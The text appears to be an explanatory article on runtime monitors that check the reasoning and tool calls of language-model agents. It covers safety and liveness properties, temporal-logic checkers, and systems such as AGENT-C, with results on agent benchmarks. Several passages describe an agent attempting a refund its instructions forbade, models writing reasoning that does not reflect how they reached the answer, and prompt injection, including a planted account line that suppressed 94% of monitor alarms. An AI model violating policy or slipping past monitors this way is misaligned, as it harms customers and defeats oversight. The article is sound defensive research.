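# Monitors that check a language model's reasoning step by step, and what they can guarantee

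## What a monitor checks and what can be proved about it

A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text so far. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and many work as agents, meaning that other software carries out the commands they write, such as a database query or a payment. A monitor is a second component that reads this output while the model is still writing and checks each step against a stated property. If a step violates the property, the monitor can block it, raise a warning or have the model try again.

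In runtime verification, a branch of computer science that predates language models, engineers attach a monitor to a running program and check its behavior against a formal rule, without first proving that the program can never break it. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that language models are good candidates for this because verifying them before deployment is impractical: their output is partly random, their makers keep updating them, and their internal reasoning is opaque.

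Some monitors come with a mathematical proof that covers everything between the language model's output and the monitor's verdict. For others, the proof covers only one part and a trained model handles the rest, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that trained model. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions, the oldest from the 1970s.

### A shop agent and its monitor

Take an agent that handles returns for an online shop. It can look up orders, check a customer's identity and pay refunds, and the shop has one firm rule for it: confirm the customer's identity before refunding anything. A run that goes well might contain these steps:

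1. a thought: the customer wants money back for order 4417;
2. a tool call that looks up the order;
3. the tool's output: 60 euros, paid by card;
4. a tool call that checks the customer's security code;
5. the tool's output: the code matches;
6. a tool call that refunds 60 euros to the card;
7. a closing message to the customer.

The model that writes the reasoning is called the generator. The whole sequence of steps is its reasoning trace, and the steps written so far form a partial trace, or prefix. In *interwhen*, a framework for steering reasoning models with monitors, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) write the trace as τ = r₀r₁…rₘ and the partial trace at step k as r₀…rₖ. The boundaries between steps are partly a convention. Their software splits the text at blank lines, at phrases such as "But wait" and at tool calls.

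The checker is the part of the monitor that returns the verdict. For the identity rule, it needs one bit of memory. It starts in the state "not confirmed", and a matching security code moves it to "confirmed". A refund call passes in the "confirmed" state, but the monitor blocks it in the "not confirmed" state because that state has no permitted move for a refund call. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider calls such a device a security automaton and draws nearly the same one for a rule against sending messages after reading a file.

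### Two errors and three verdicts

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is when it passes a step that violates the property. For example, it might treat a customer's message "yes, it's really me" as confirmation of identity and let the refund go through. A false rejection is when it flags a step that satisfies the property. This could happen if an update changed the identity tool's output from "match" to "OK" and the monitor didn't recognise the new word, so a customer who gave the right code was refused a refund.

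A checker is sound if it never accepts something it should reject, and complete if it never rejects something it should accept. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor that blocks every refund is sound and one that blocks none is complete. Schneider generalizes the point about soundness by noting that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces every looser one, so a monitor that permits no execution enforces every rule.

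Papers use "sound" and "complete" in different senses, sometimes within a few pages. When Bhat and colleagues describe translating a written policy into checking code, soundness means that the code's output matches the rule on all inputs, which excludes both errors, and completeness means that every rule in the policy has some code. A few paragraphs earlier, they call the whole system sound because it returns only answers that satisfied its checkers. In their conclusion, complete checkers are those that "catch all violating trajectories", which is soundness in the sense just defined. One of their theorems also has "soundness" in its name, but it guarantees only that, under certain assumptions, the steered model is at least as likely to comply as the unsteered one. It helps to know which error such a claim excludes, and whether that error is judged against the shop's intention, the rule as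 code or the checker's own output.

Bhat and colleagues define a rule as a function that takes a partial trace and returns true, false or unknown, where unknown means that the trace does not yet contain enough information to decide. The identity rule can return all three. After step 1 the verdict is unknown, because the agent has neither confirmed nor refunded anything. After step 5 it is true, and it stays true if one confirmation is enough for the whole conversation. If the agent had skipped from step 3 to the refund, the verdict would have become false at the refund call.

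In working software, a checker often returns unknown simply because an input is missing. Bhat and colleagues give an example from a test set of simulated retail tasks, where the policy allows a refund for a cancelled order only to the original source of payment. The checker compares the refund's target with the payment source. If the payment source has not appeared in the trace, the checker cannot make the comparison and returns unknown.

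How the monitor responds to an unknown verdict matters more than the label itself. Bhat and colleagues count a trace as compliant if no partial trace ever gets the verdict false, and in their analysis an unknown verdict does not interrupt the generator. This is clearly right for the identity rule, because otherwise the agent could never take its first step. It is riskier for the payment rule, because if the verdict is unknown at the moment of the refund, the money goes to an account that nobody has checked. A cautious shop could treat unknown as false whenever the action is irreversible, but this would cause more false rejections.

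A second difference is whether a verdict can change later. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes an observer who sees a run one state at a time and should declare a property satisfied only if every possible extension of the run so far also satisfies it, so a verdict of "true" is final. The definition in *interwhen* doesn't require this, so a rule may return true at a first refund and false at a second. A monitor builder who wants final verdicts has to write the rule so that its verdicts can't change. Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, offers ways to do this.

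### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) extended an existing method for proving programs correct to programs that run as several processes at once. For single-process programs, researchers already distinguished partial correctness, which means that if the program stops, its result is right, from termination, which means that it does stop. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, it introduced safety and liveness as the proper generalisations of these two properties. A safety property limits what a program may do, and a liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Lamport took both words from Petri nets, a notation for concurrent systems, where they have very different formal meanings.

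Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the pair its standard formal shape. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and for a program that stops they repeat the last state forever. A property is simply a set of executions. Write σ for an execution, σ[..i] for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if σ ∉ P implies that there is an i such that σ[..i]β ∉ P for every β.
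- P is a liveness property if for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes afterwards can repair the violation. Alpern and Schneider call such a violation "irremediable". With a liveness property, any beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

The identity rule is a safety property. A refund call with no confirmation before it violates the rule at an identifiable step in the trace, and a later confirmation cannot undo the violation. "The customer eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, because however long the agent has delayed, it can still reply in the next step. A monitor would therefore never see a violation of it.

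Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "The agent pays the refund, and only after confirming identity" has a safety part (no refund before confirmation) and a liveness part (a refund is eventually paid). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

To prove this for a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P. An execution belongs to P̄ exactly when each of its prefixes can be extended to an execution in P. Let L be the set of all executions except those in P̄ but outside P. An execution is in both P̄ and L exactly when it is in P, because L leaves out only the rest of P̄. It remains to show that L is a liveness property. Suppose it is not. Then some prefix has all its continuations outside L, so they are all in P̄ but outside P. Removing them from P̄ leaves a smaller safety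 property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of P̄.

The useful object in this proof for someone building a monitor is P̄, the part of the requirement whose violations show up on a partial trace. A checker for P̄ rejects no trace that satisfies P, and it misses only failures in which something that should happen never does. These properties don't guarantee that P̄ can be computed for a given requirement, but it is easy to compute for the shop rule.

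### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Preventing a violation requires more than detecting it. Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is observe the steps of a run and stop the run before a forbidden step. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way. Compilers and theorem provers do not, since they analyse a program's text and can draw conclusions about runs that have not happened.

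This set-up places three requirements on the monitor. It must judge each run by itself, because it has no access to other runs. If it rejects a prefix, it must also reject every continuation of that prefix. The run might end there, so the monitor cannot accept a bad prefix on the chance that a later step will fix it. Finally, any rejection must come after finitely many steps. Rules that meet all three requirements are safety properties, so a monitor of this kind cannot enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Basin and colleagues (2012), who later refined Schneider's setting, summarize the finding as two conditions: the sequence of actions is enough to decide whether a run complies, and nothing bad happens on any prefix of a compliant run.

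Schneider notes that monitors that can either stop the agent or send it an error message enforce the same policies as monitors that can only stop it. Later work proved, however, that monitors that can suppress the target's actions and insert their own can enforce some properties beyond safety. For example, if the shop's monitor can send the reply to the customer itself, it no longer depends on the agent to do so.

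Some safety properties cannot be enforced, so the converse of the result is false. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation is easy to see and impossible to undo, but a monitor cannot enforce it because halting the program does not stop time from passing. A monitor could enforce the rule if the limit were counted in execution steps, since a halted program takes no more steps. Similarly, a monitor can hold a language model to a limit of 2,000 tokens (the word-sized pieces in which a model writes), but it can only report violations of a thirty-second limit.

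The monitor must also be able to stop the agent, its input must match what the agent actually does, and the agent must be unable to tamper with it. In the shop, every refund must pass through the monitor, and the agent must not be able to change the bit that records the confirmation. Under these conditions, several monitors running in tandem enforce all their rules, so a shop with thirty rules can have thirty small checkers.

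A monitor that enforces a rule by halting the system can leave a task half done. Another of Schneider's examples is a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule but can't make the seller deliver, and a seller who takes the money and then stops hasn't broken the rule. Similarly, suppose the shop agent books the returned goods into the warehouse and the monitor then halts it because the identity check is missing. The identity rule holds, but the customer has neither the goods nor a refund.

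Bhat and colleagues openly accept this drawback. They say they want the system to either produce a compliant trace for each task or abstain, that is, return no answer. This is the same guarantee as partial correctness, Lamport's starting point, because any output has passed the checks but the system may not produce one.

### Properties of reasoning

The identity rule concerns actions. Applied to the reasoning itself, the same definitions separate three requirements that people often mention in one breath.

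The requirement that each step follow from the earlier ones is a safety property. A step that does not follow violates it, and a checker can in principle flag that step as soon as the generator writes it. It is less clear whether a monitor should act on the flag, because reasoning models often try a hypothesis, find that it fails and go back. Under this strict requirement, a wrong step still counts as a violation after the model abandons it. A milder requirement is that the answer must not rest on an invalid step. This is also a safety property, but it is violated only when the generator commits to an answer, and the monitor has to work out which earlier steps the answer uses. A strict monitor catches errors sooner, but it also interrupts generators that were about to correct themselves.

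"If an answer comes, it is correct" is also a safety property, which Alpern and Schneider list among their examples as partial correctness. But a violation appears only when the answer does, and in most tasks worth automating nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. Checking steps is attractive largely because it replaces this property with one that a monitor can evaluate earlier and locally.

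"The argument reaches its goal" is a liveness property. No partial trace can refute it, because a proof attempt that has failed for 500 steps may still produce the missing lemma at step 501. With a length limit, the property becomes "no trace runs past step 40 without having reached the goal." A partial trace can violate this property by taking a forty-first step with the goal still open, and a monitor enforces it by stopping the generator at step 40. The limit keeps the user from waiting indefinitely, but it doesn't make a proof more likely to appear, and a tight limit cuts off arguments that would have succeeded. Process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a trace, may predict from step 10 that an argument will fail, but these predictions have an error rate and don't settle whether the argument will reach its goal.

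A monitor cannot tell from a single trace whether an answer depends on a piece of information it should not depend on. Suppose the shop wants refund decisions to be independent of the customer's name. The agent refuses a refund, and its trace mentions only that the return period has expired. The agent might still have approved the same late return under another name, and the monitor would need more than this trace to find out.

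Clarkson and Schneider built the general theory of such requirements. Their main example is noninterference, a confidentiality rule that commands from users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. Whether a trace is acceptable under this rule depends on whether the system also allows a second trace with the high-clearance users' commands removed. A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every one of the system's traces belongs to the set. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of the system's traces is one of those sets. Schneider's monitor examines each trace in isolation, so it cannot check a requirement that depends on which other traces the system allows.

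Some hyperproperties are nonetheless easy to refute. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation can be shown by at most k traces, however those traces continue. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1. For an agent that always responds to the same input in the same way, independence from the name is 2-safety, because two different decisions on the same request under two names prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider also show that every k-safety requirement on a system can be turned into an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. So a monitor that watches two copies of the shop agent, identical except for the customer's name, only has to check an ordinary safety property, though running both copies takes twice the computation.

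Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two runs may differ by chance, and a pair of different decisions doesn't prove that the model treats names unequally. The shop would have to require equal refund rates across names instead, and no finite set of runs can settle whether a requirement on averages is met. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of mean response time over all executions. However slow the runs observed so far, enough quick ones would bring the mean back down. Testing can show that unequal treatment of names is very probable or very improbable, but no monitor can return a final false.

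Schneider describes a workaround, which is to enforce a stricter safety property that implies the independence one wants. If the agent never sees the name before it decides, the name cannot sway the decision, and a monitor can check that on a single trace. This also blocks runs in which the agent would have looked at the name and ignored it.

Blocking additional runs can never break a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but blocking every run except those that output the secret makes the system leak it every time. Similarly, suppose the shop's agent grants some late returns and refuses others without regard to customers' names. If an identity monitor regularly misreads names in an unfamiliar script and blocks those refunds,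 it makes an even-handed system treat customers with those names worse.

### Where a guarantee can fail

There are four ways something can still be wrong after a monitor passes a model's reasoning, and a proof that rules out one of them does not rule out the other three.

A monitor's formal specification may not match what people meant. In Schneider's file-reading example, the automaton captures the informal requirement only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, and some of these may lie deep inside the system. The shop's rule has the same weakness if the agent can issue store credit through a different tool. Bhat and colleagues found this problem in simulated telecom support, where the written policy let the agent top up a customer's data by at most 2 GB but the task required exactly 2 GB. A checker proved correct against the written policy would have allowed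 a top-up of 1 GB. They then added rules drawn from a small number of traces, and the average score of their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-30B, rose from 42.1% to 71.1%. The score measures task success as well as compliance, but such a large gain suggests that the written policy had left out a good deal. Checking specifications is more pressing now that language models can draft formal rules from ordinary prose. Ferrando argues that nobody should accept these drafts without formal validation, because subtle flaws in them could undermine the monitor's guarantees.

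A checker computes with values such as "payment source: card", which must first be extracted from the generator's text. In a tool call, the values are in named fields, so a simple parser is enough. In free reasoning, the extractor is normally another call to a language model, which can misread the text. Bhat and colleagues therefore guarantee that answers satisfy all checkers except where the extraction goes wrong. In their own tests, they found no extraction errors in about 14,600 tool calls, and errors in 0.04% of the states extracted from reasoning about mazes. These conditions were favorable, because a position in a maze is much easier to extract than whether a customer "has been informed of the fees".

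**The checker.** Even with the right rule and the right values, the checker can compute the wrong verdict. Proof is most useful against this kind of error. Bhat and colleagues have a language model write checkers in Lean, along with proofs that each checker agrees with its formal specification. Lean is a proof assistant whose small kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a human needs to inspect only the specification. No comparable proof is available when the checker is itself a trained model. Its error rate can be measured on a particular kind of trace, but may be different on another kind.

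Ferrando says bluntly that a monitor supervises a model's observable behaviour and does not verify its internal reasoning. This hardly matters for the identity rule, because the refund call in the trace is what moves the money. It matters more for a written argument, because the model can write a respectable one and reach its answer some other way. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) tests reasoning models on questions about time and scores the written reasoning separately from the answer. A program checks every step of the reasoning against the known constraints. The results fall into four groups: the reasoning and the answer are both right, both are wrong, the answer is right but at least one step is invalid, or every step is valid but the answer is wrong. The benchmark labels the third group spurious guessing.

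A step checker catches spurious guesses but passes valid chains with wrong answers, unless it also checks the move from the last step to the answer. Even when the chain and answer are both right, the generator may have reached the answer first and written the chain to fit. Testing for this requires changing the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes, which means comparing several runs.

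## Temporal-logic monitors for rules about the order of events

Whether a refund breaks the shop's identity rule depends on what happened before it. Engineers often write rules of this kind in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL adds operators for time to propositional logic. Its smallest units are atomic propositions, statements that a program can test on a single event, such as "this event is a refund call".

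The standard operators look ahead. X p means that p holds at the next event, F p that it holds now or at some later event, and G p that it holds now and at every later event. Past-time LTL adds operators that look back. The shop needs only O p, read "once p", which is true if p holds now or held at some earlier event. The rule that a refund requires an earlier identity check then becomes:

G (refund → O confirmed)

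A past-time formula can state the rule as "whenever a refund occurs, a confirmation must already have occurred." A formula that only looks ahead can express the same rule as "no refund until a confirmation, which may never come," but the past-time version translates more directly into a monitor.

### The one-bit monitor on five events

"Once confirmed" is true at event i if event i is a confirmation, or if "once confirmed" was already true at event i−1. So the monitor needs only its one bit of memory, here called m. Let cᵢ be 1 if event i is a matching security code, and let rᵢ be 1 if it is a refund call. Starting from m₀ = 0, the monitor computes two values at each event:

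mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁ ∨ cᵢ

vᵢ = ¬rᵢ ∨ mᵢ

It reports a violation when vᵢ is 0. Suppose a customer mistypes the code and the agent tries to pay anyway:

| Event | cᵢ | rᵢ | mᵢ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order lookup | 0 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| 2. Code check, no match | 0 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| 3. Refund call, 60 euros | 0 | 1 | 0 | violation |
| 4. Code check, match | 1 | 0 | 1 | pass |
| 5. Refund call, 60 euros | 0 | 1 | 1 | pass |

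Every past-time operator has a similar recurrence, so a monitor for a past-time formula stores roughly one bit per operator and does a fixed amount of work per event, however long the conversation is. For formulas about future events, the usual method is to compile the formula into a finite automaton, which can be much larger than the formula.

How the monitor handles event 5 depends on a design decision that the table doesn't show. The formula begins with G, so the refund call at event 3 has already made it false for the whole trace. A monitor that blocks everything after a violation would also block event 5, and the customer who mistyped a code would never get the money. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) avoids this by separating attempts from completed effects. If the monitor blocks event 3, no refund has taken place, and the completed events 1, 2, 4 and 5 satisfy the rule.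 The monitor should therefore check whether the pending action is acceptable given what has actually happened, while an audit log keeps the rejected attempt. Resetting the monitor after every rejection would also erase confirmations that the customer did give, although it looks simpler.

### Formulas that never get a verdict

LTL formulas usually describe infinite sequences, while a monitor has only a prefix. A prefix is bad if every continuation violates the formula, and good if every continuation satisfies it. In the three-valued semantics of Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, a monitor returns false on bad prefixes, true on good ones and "inconclusive" on the rest, so true and false are both final. Under the refund rule, events 1 to 3 form a bad prefix if the refund at event 3 goes through. Events 1, 2 and 4 alone form a good prefix, because after a confirmation no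 later refund can break the rule.

Some formulas have neither. An example is G F p, "p holds infinitely often", where p means that the agent saves a backup. After any finite number of events, the agent might save a backup every day from then on or never save one again, so a monitor for this formula would always return "inconclusive".

In 2006, Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined a formula as monitorable after a given prefix if some finite continuation leads to a final verdict. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a formula monitorable if this holds after every prefix. The two definitions differ on a rule such as "the first action is an order lookup, and the agent saves backups infinitely often". Under the first definition, the rule is monitorable before the agent starts, because a wrong first action would falsify it. It is not monitorable under the second, because no verdict can follow once the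 first action is a lookup.

A property can be monitorable without being a safety property. For example, "The customer eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, but it is monitorable because a reply makes it permanently true. "Every question eventually gets an answer", or G (question → F answer), is not monitorable, because after any prefix the agent might answer everything from then on or might ignore the next question forever. Even for a monitorable formula, monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, so a monitor checking for the customer's reply may run forever without reaching one.

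Agent sessions end, so Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version of LTL for finite traces. They give each prefix one of four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, currently satisfied or currently violated. While a question to the shop agent is unanswered, the answering rule is "currently violated", and once the agent answers, the rule becomes "currently satisfied". When the session ends, the current verdict becomes final. On a finite trace, "infinitely often p" means that p holds at the last event.

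This gives a verdict in an audit, but it doesn't help a monitor that has to act during the run. The system of Xiao and colleagues blocks an action only when it causes a permanent violation, so it lets an agent with an unanswered question continue and records the failure when the session closes. They prove that live blocking and later evaluation agree for safety properties, provided the rule's assumptions about the environment hold. This proof doesn't cover the answering rule, which is not a safety property.

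If the agent writes a complete plan before it acts, a checker can examine the planned actions in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose plans are short programs in restricted Python. One of its rules for a security team is that every open incident ticket must eventually be closed. The software turns the plan into a finite-state model, and a model checker (a program that explores all paths through such a model) looks for a path on which a ticket stays open. If it finds one, the planning language model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. To keep the finite-state model finite, the software treats each loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so the checker may reject a safe plan because of a path that the real program would never take.

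### Answered within k steps

When there is no plan to inspect, the usual solution is a deadline. "Every question gets an answer within the next k events" is a safety property, and a monitor needs only a counter to check it. The counter starts from zero at the oldest unanswered question and increases by one at each later event, and an answer clears it. If it reaches k at an event that isn't an answer, the prefix is bad. With k = 3 and a question at event 2, an agent that does order lookups at events 3, 4 and 5 breaks the rule at event 5. The rule can also be written in past-time form, as the condition that at every event, any question from k events ago has since been answered.

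*FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a protocol for checking AI-written designs, code and agents against the original request, builds this restriction into its rule language. Its rules may refer to the future only through fixed patterns such as "next" and "within", and the monitors for these patterns report a violation at the shortest bad prefix.

A deadline makes the rule stricter than the original, since an agent that answers at event k+1 fails. It also makes the verdict depend on what counts as an event. Ferrando points out that a limit of six observations applies to the filtered sequence that reaches the monitor. If someone later filters out diagnostic messages to save computation, an old approval looks more recent. Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's own actions, so a tool's output doesn't add to the count.

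### AGENT-C

The one-bit monitor also doesn't record which order the code was for. A matching code for order 4417 sets the bit, and the agent can then refund order 5120, which belongs to someone else. A rule needs variables to require that both events involve the same order.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called AGENT-C for such rules. Its rule language has five main predicates. Forall and Exists constrain single tool calls. Before requires that some call came earlier, After requires that some call come later, and Seq requires that two calls occur in a given order. The shop's rule, with the order number included, could read:

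Before(refund(order = a), True, check_code(order = b), a = b ∧ output = "match")

"True" means that the rule applies to every refund. A condition in its place could restrict the rule to refunds above 100 euros, for example. AGENT-C translates the rule into first-order logic, in which statements can range over all positions in a trace. Writing T for the tool called at a position, x for its order number and y for its output, the translation is:

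∀t: T(t) = refund ⇒ ∃s < t: T(s) = check_code ∧ x(s) = x(t) ∧ y(s) = "match"

Rules can also look up stored data through read-only functions that the tool developers provide. One such function compares the refund's target with the order's recorded payment method, so the monitor can check the payment rule even if the payment method never appeared in the trace. The checkers of Bhat and colleagues return "unknown" in that situation.

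When the generator proposes a call, AGENT-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 checks whether at least one finite continuation of the trace satisfies all the rules. If it finds one, the call goes ahead. Kamath and colleagues also considered requiring the trace so far to guarantee that the rules will hold, but that would be too strict because almost any trace could still go wrong later.

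When a tool call breaks a rule, AGENT-C makes the model try again. Language models produce a probability for each possible next token, and with an open model, software can control which token comes next, a method called constrained generation. AGENT-C has the model write a tool name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, the software deletes only that argument and continues from there. If the finished call breaks a rule, the software deletes the whole call. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose all these probabilities, so for those models AGENT-C discards the whole output and prompts again. If the retries run out, AGENT-C makes no real call and gives the model an error message on its next turn.

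Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail cases and 50 airline booking cases. They compared AGENT-C with two other guardrails on open models. DynaGuard is a trained model that judges whether the agent's behavior follows a policy written in English, and AgentSpec checks actions against hand-written rules with triggers and conditions. Utility in the table is the share of retail tasks the agent completed without breaking policy.

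| Agent and guardrail | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AGENT-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5, AGENT-C | 100% | 73.6% |

Conformance was also 100% in every other test, including 17 adversarial cases in each domain. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in only 23.5% of the adversarial retail cases and completed the harmful task in 29.4%. In one case, a simulated customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card, and the model attempted the refund although its instructions forbade it.

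Utility usually rises too, since a task that breaks policy counts as a failure and a blocked agent can try again. An exception is airline booking, where Qwen3-32B scored 35.8% with AGENT-C and 38.7% with AgentSpec. Enforcement also makes runs longer. Across the ordinary tasks in both domains, Qwen3-32B runs averaged 480 seconds with AGENT-C and 333 seconds without a guardrail.

Deleting single arguments improved retail utility as well as speed with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing these deletions with full re-prompting lowered utility from 42.1% to 36.5%, while conformance stayed at 100%.

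### What the 100% assumes

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies and AGENT-C releases a tool call, the longer trace also complies. Apart from harmless error messages, AGENT-C releases a call only after the solver has found a compliant continuation. By induction, every run that ends normally complies. The proof does not depend on the generator, so it holds even for a weak model or one under attack. If the evaluation judged traces by the same formal rules that AGENT-C enforces, the theorem predicts 100% compliance, and the utility scores are the more informative result.

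The proof takes the rules as given. Kamath and colleagues wrote them by hand from τ-bench's policy documents. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set for the retail tasks. That set contained some extra checks and produced the same conformance and utility with Qwen3-8B. The matching results are encouraging, but they don't prove that either set of rules matches the policy. In one of Shashank's coding tasks, two independent formal readings and three language models all gave an ambiguous phrase the same wrong meaning, and the protocol certified three faulty programs.

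The guarantee also depends on the log being accurate. The τ-bench policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before certain actions. A customer's "yes" is a chat message, not a tool call, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool named action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record the approval in the trace. If the model misreads "I'd like to think about it" as a yes and calls the tool, the log contains a confirmation and the solver accepts the next step. The theorem still holds for the logged events, but the customer never agreed. Ferrando argues that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval. Shashank would call such a rule delegated, meaning it holds only while the model behaves correctly, whereas an enforced rule holds whatever the model proposes.

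Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' data during the run. Ferrando's proof that the monitor prevents violations requires checks and effects to happen one after another. Otherwise, two parallel refund calls could both pass a rule that allows one refund per order, because neither refund had happened when the monitor checked the other.

The guarantee covers tool calls but not the text the customer reads, so an agent may still promise an improper refund even if it never pays one. If the agent tries to finish without making a call that an After rule requires, AGENT-C ends the run with an error status, and the theorem about complete runs does not cover that run.

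The solver is a smaller concern. It may fail to decide a difficult formula within its two-minute limit, but AGENT-C accepts a call only if the solver returns a positive answer, so a timeout can cause a false rejection but never a false acceptance.

### Dead ends

A monitor that blocks bad steps can leave the agent with no permitted step. Suppose the shop has two rules. After the agent books returned goods into the warehouse, it must pay a refund before the session ends. After it transfers the customer to a human colleague, it may not pay a refund. An agent that books the goods and then transfers the customer has not yet broken either rule, but it can no longer comply with both. Paying a refund would break the second rule, and ending the session without one would break the first.

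Two separate monitors would miss this, because each checks only its own rule. Shashank encountered the same problem when searching for contradictory requirements, because a prefix without a violation may already have no acceptable continuation. The search therefore looks ahead one step further than the longest deadline in the rules.

Type-constrained decoding, a method for generating computer code, is designed to avoid dead ends. In a typed programming language, a variable declared as a number cannot hold a text. A simple filter might therefore reject the beginning

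let n: number = "abc"

but this line can still become valid if the model continues with .length, which gives the number of characters. The decoder keeps track of what type the unfinished expression has and which types it could still reach. It allows a token only if at least one complete, correctly typed program begins with the resulting text. Every accepted prefix can then be completed, so the model never reaches a point where all tokens are forbidden. The difficulty moves to the search for a possible completion, which the decoder must perform while the model is writing.

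AGENT-C applies the same idea to tool calls. Its solver searches for a continuation that satisfies all the rules together. In the warehouse example, it would reject the transfer as soon as the agent proposed it, and the agent could still pay the refund first.

Its protection is weaker than in code generation because an agent doesn't produce every event in its trace. Suppose the agent has booked the goods but the customer cannot supply the right security code. The solver can always construct a continuation in which the next code check returns "match", because the rules don't exclude that result. But the check may never return "match", and the agent then owes a refund that it may not pay. Whoever writes the rules has to prevent this, for instance by requiring the identity check before the goods go into the warehouse. The generator may also fail to propose a compliant continuation within its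 allotted retries, even when one exists.

### What existing logs contain

AGENT-C writes its own log with exactly the fields its rules need, but companies that want to audit agents already in use have to work with the logs they have. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well temporal rules work on such logs. They used MonPoly, an existing monitor, to check recorded runs from three public benchmarks, without running any agents themselves. MonPoly's logic extends past-time LTL with variables for data and with time windows, such as "once in the last 24 hours".

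AgentDojo consists of tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time and end in a harmful one. R-Judge is a collection of records of agent behavior labeled safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules that, like the refund rule, require approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and operating devices.

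| Benchmark | Alarms on harmful runs | Alarms on harmless runs | Runs with a recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 | 0 of 6,899 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | no harmless runs | 6 of 483 |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 | 2 of 571 |

The results in the other columns follow from the last one. If a log never contains an approval, "once approved" is false at every event, and G (risky → O approved) reduces to G ¬risky. The monitor then raises an alarm at every risky action, regardless of what came before. As Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The effect is worst in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs, because paying bills is part of a banking agent's normal work.

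A better monitor would not help. On the STAC chains, MonPoly, a separately developed monitor, and a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked correctness proof each flagged 347 cases. The proof covers the step from events to verdict, but not the program that turns raw tool names into events. That program used keywords and classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools exactly right. The proof also can't restore an approval that nobody logged. Ferrando states the general condition that if two traces look the same to a monitor but deserve different verdicts, the monitor can't be right about both.

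Better logging alone would not help with AgentDojo. Each run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes later. In τ-bench, by contrast, users average about seven turns, and Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a data-changing call in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But none of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so Kamath and colleagues had to add a tool that does.

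Checking earlier events did change the results where the logs recorded relevant ones. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval condition with a rule that the payee must appear as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. This refined rule raised alarms on 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the general payment rule, but it also detected fewer successful attacks (70.0%, compared with 79.2%). The alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs for this model. Across the 700 harmless banking runs pooled from different models, the refined rule removed 75 alarms and added none.

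Attackers could exploit the refined rule by planting a single line in the format of an account entry. The line made the attacker's account look familiar and suppressed 94% of the alarms on banking payments. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a payee only if a lookup made by the agent itself had returned the name. None of the planted lines they tested got past this version, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. The rule no longer protects against an attacker who can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

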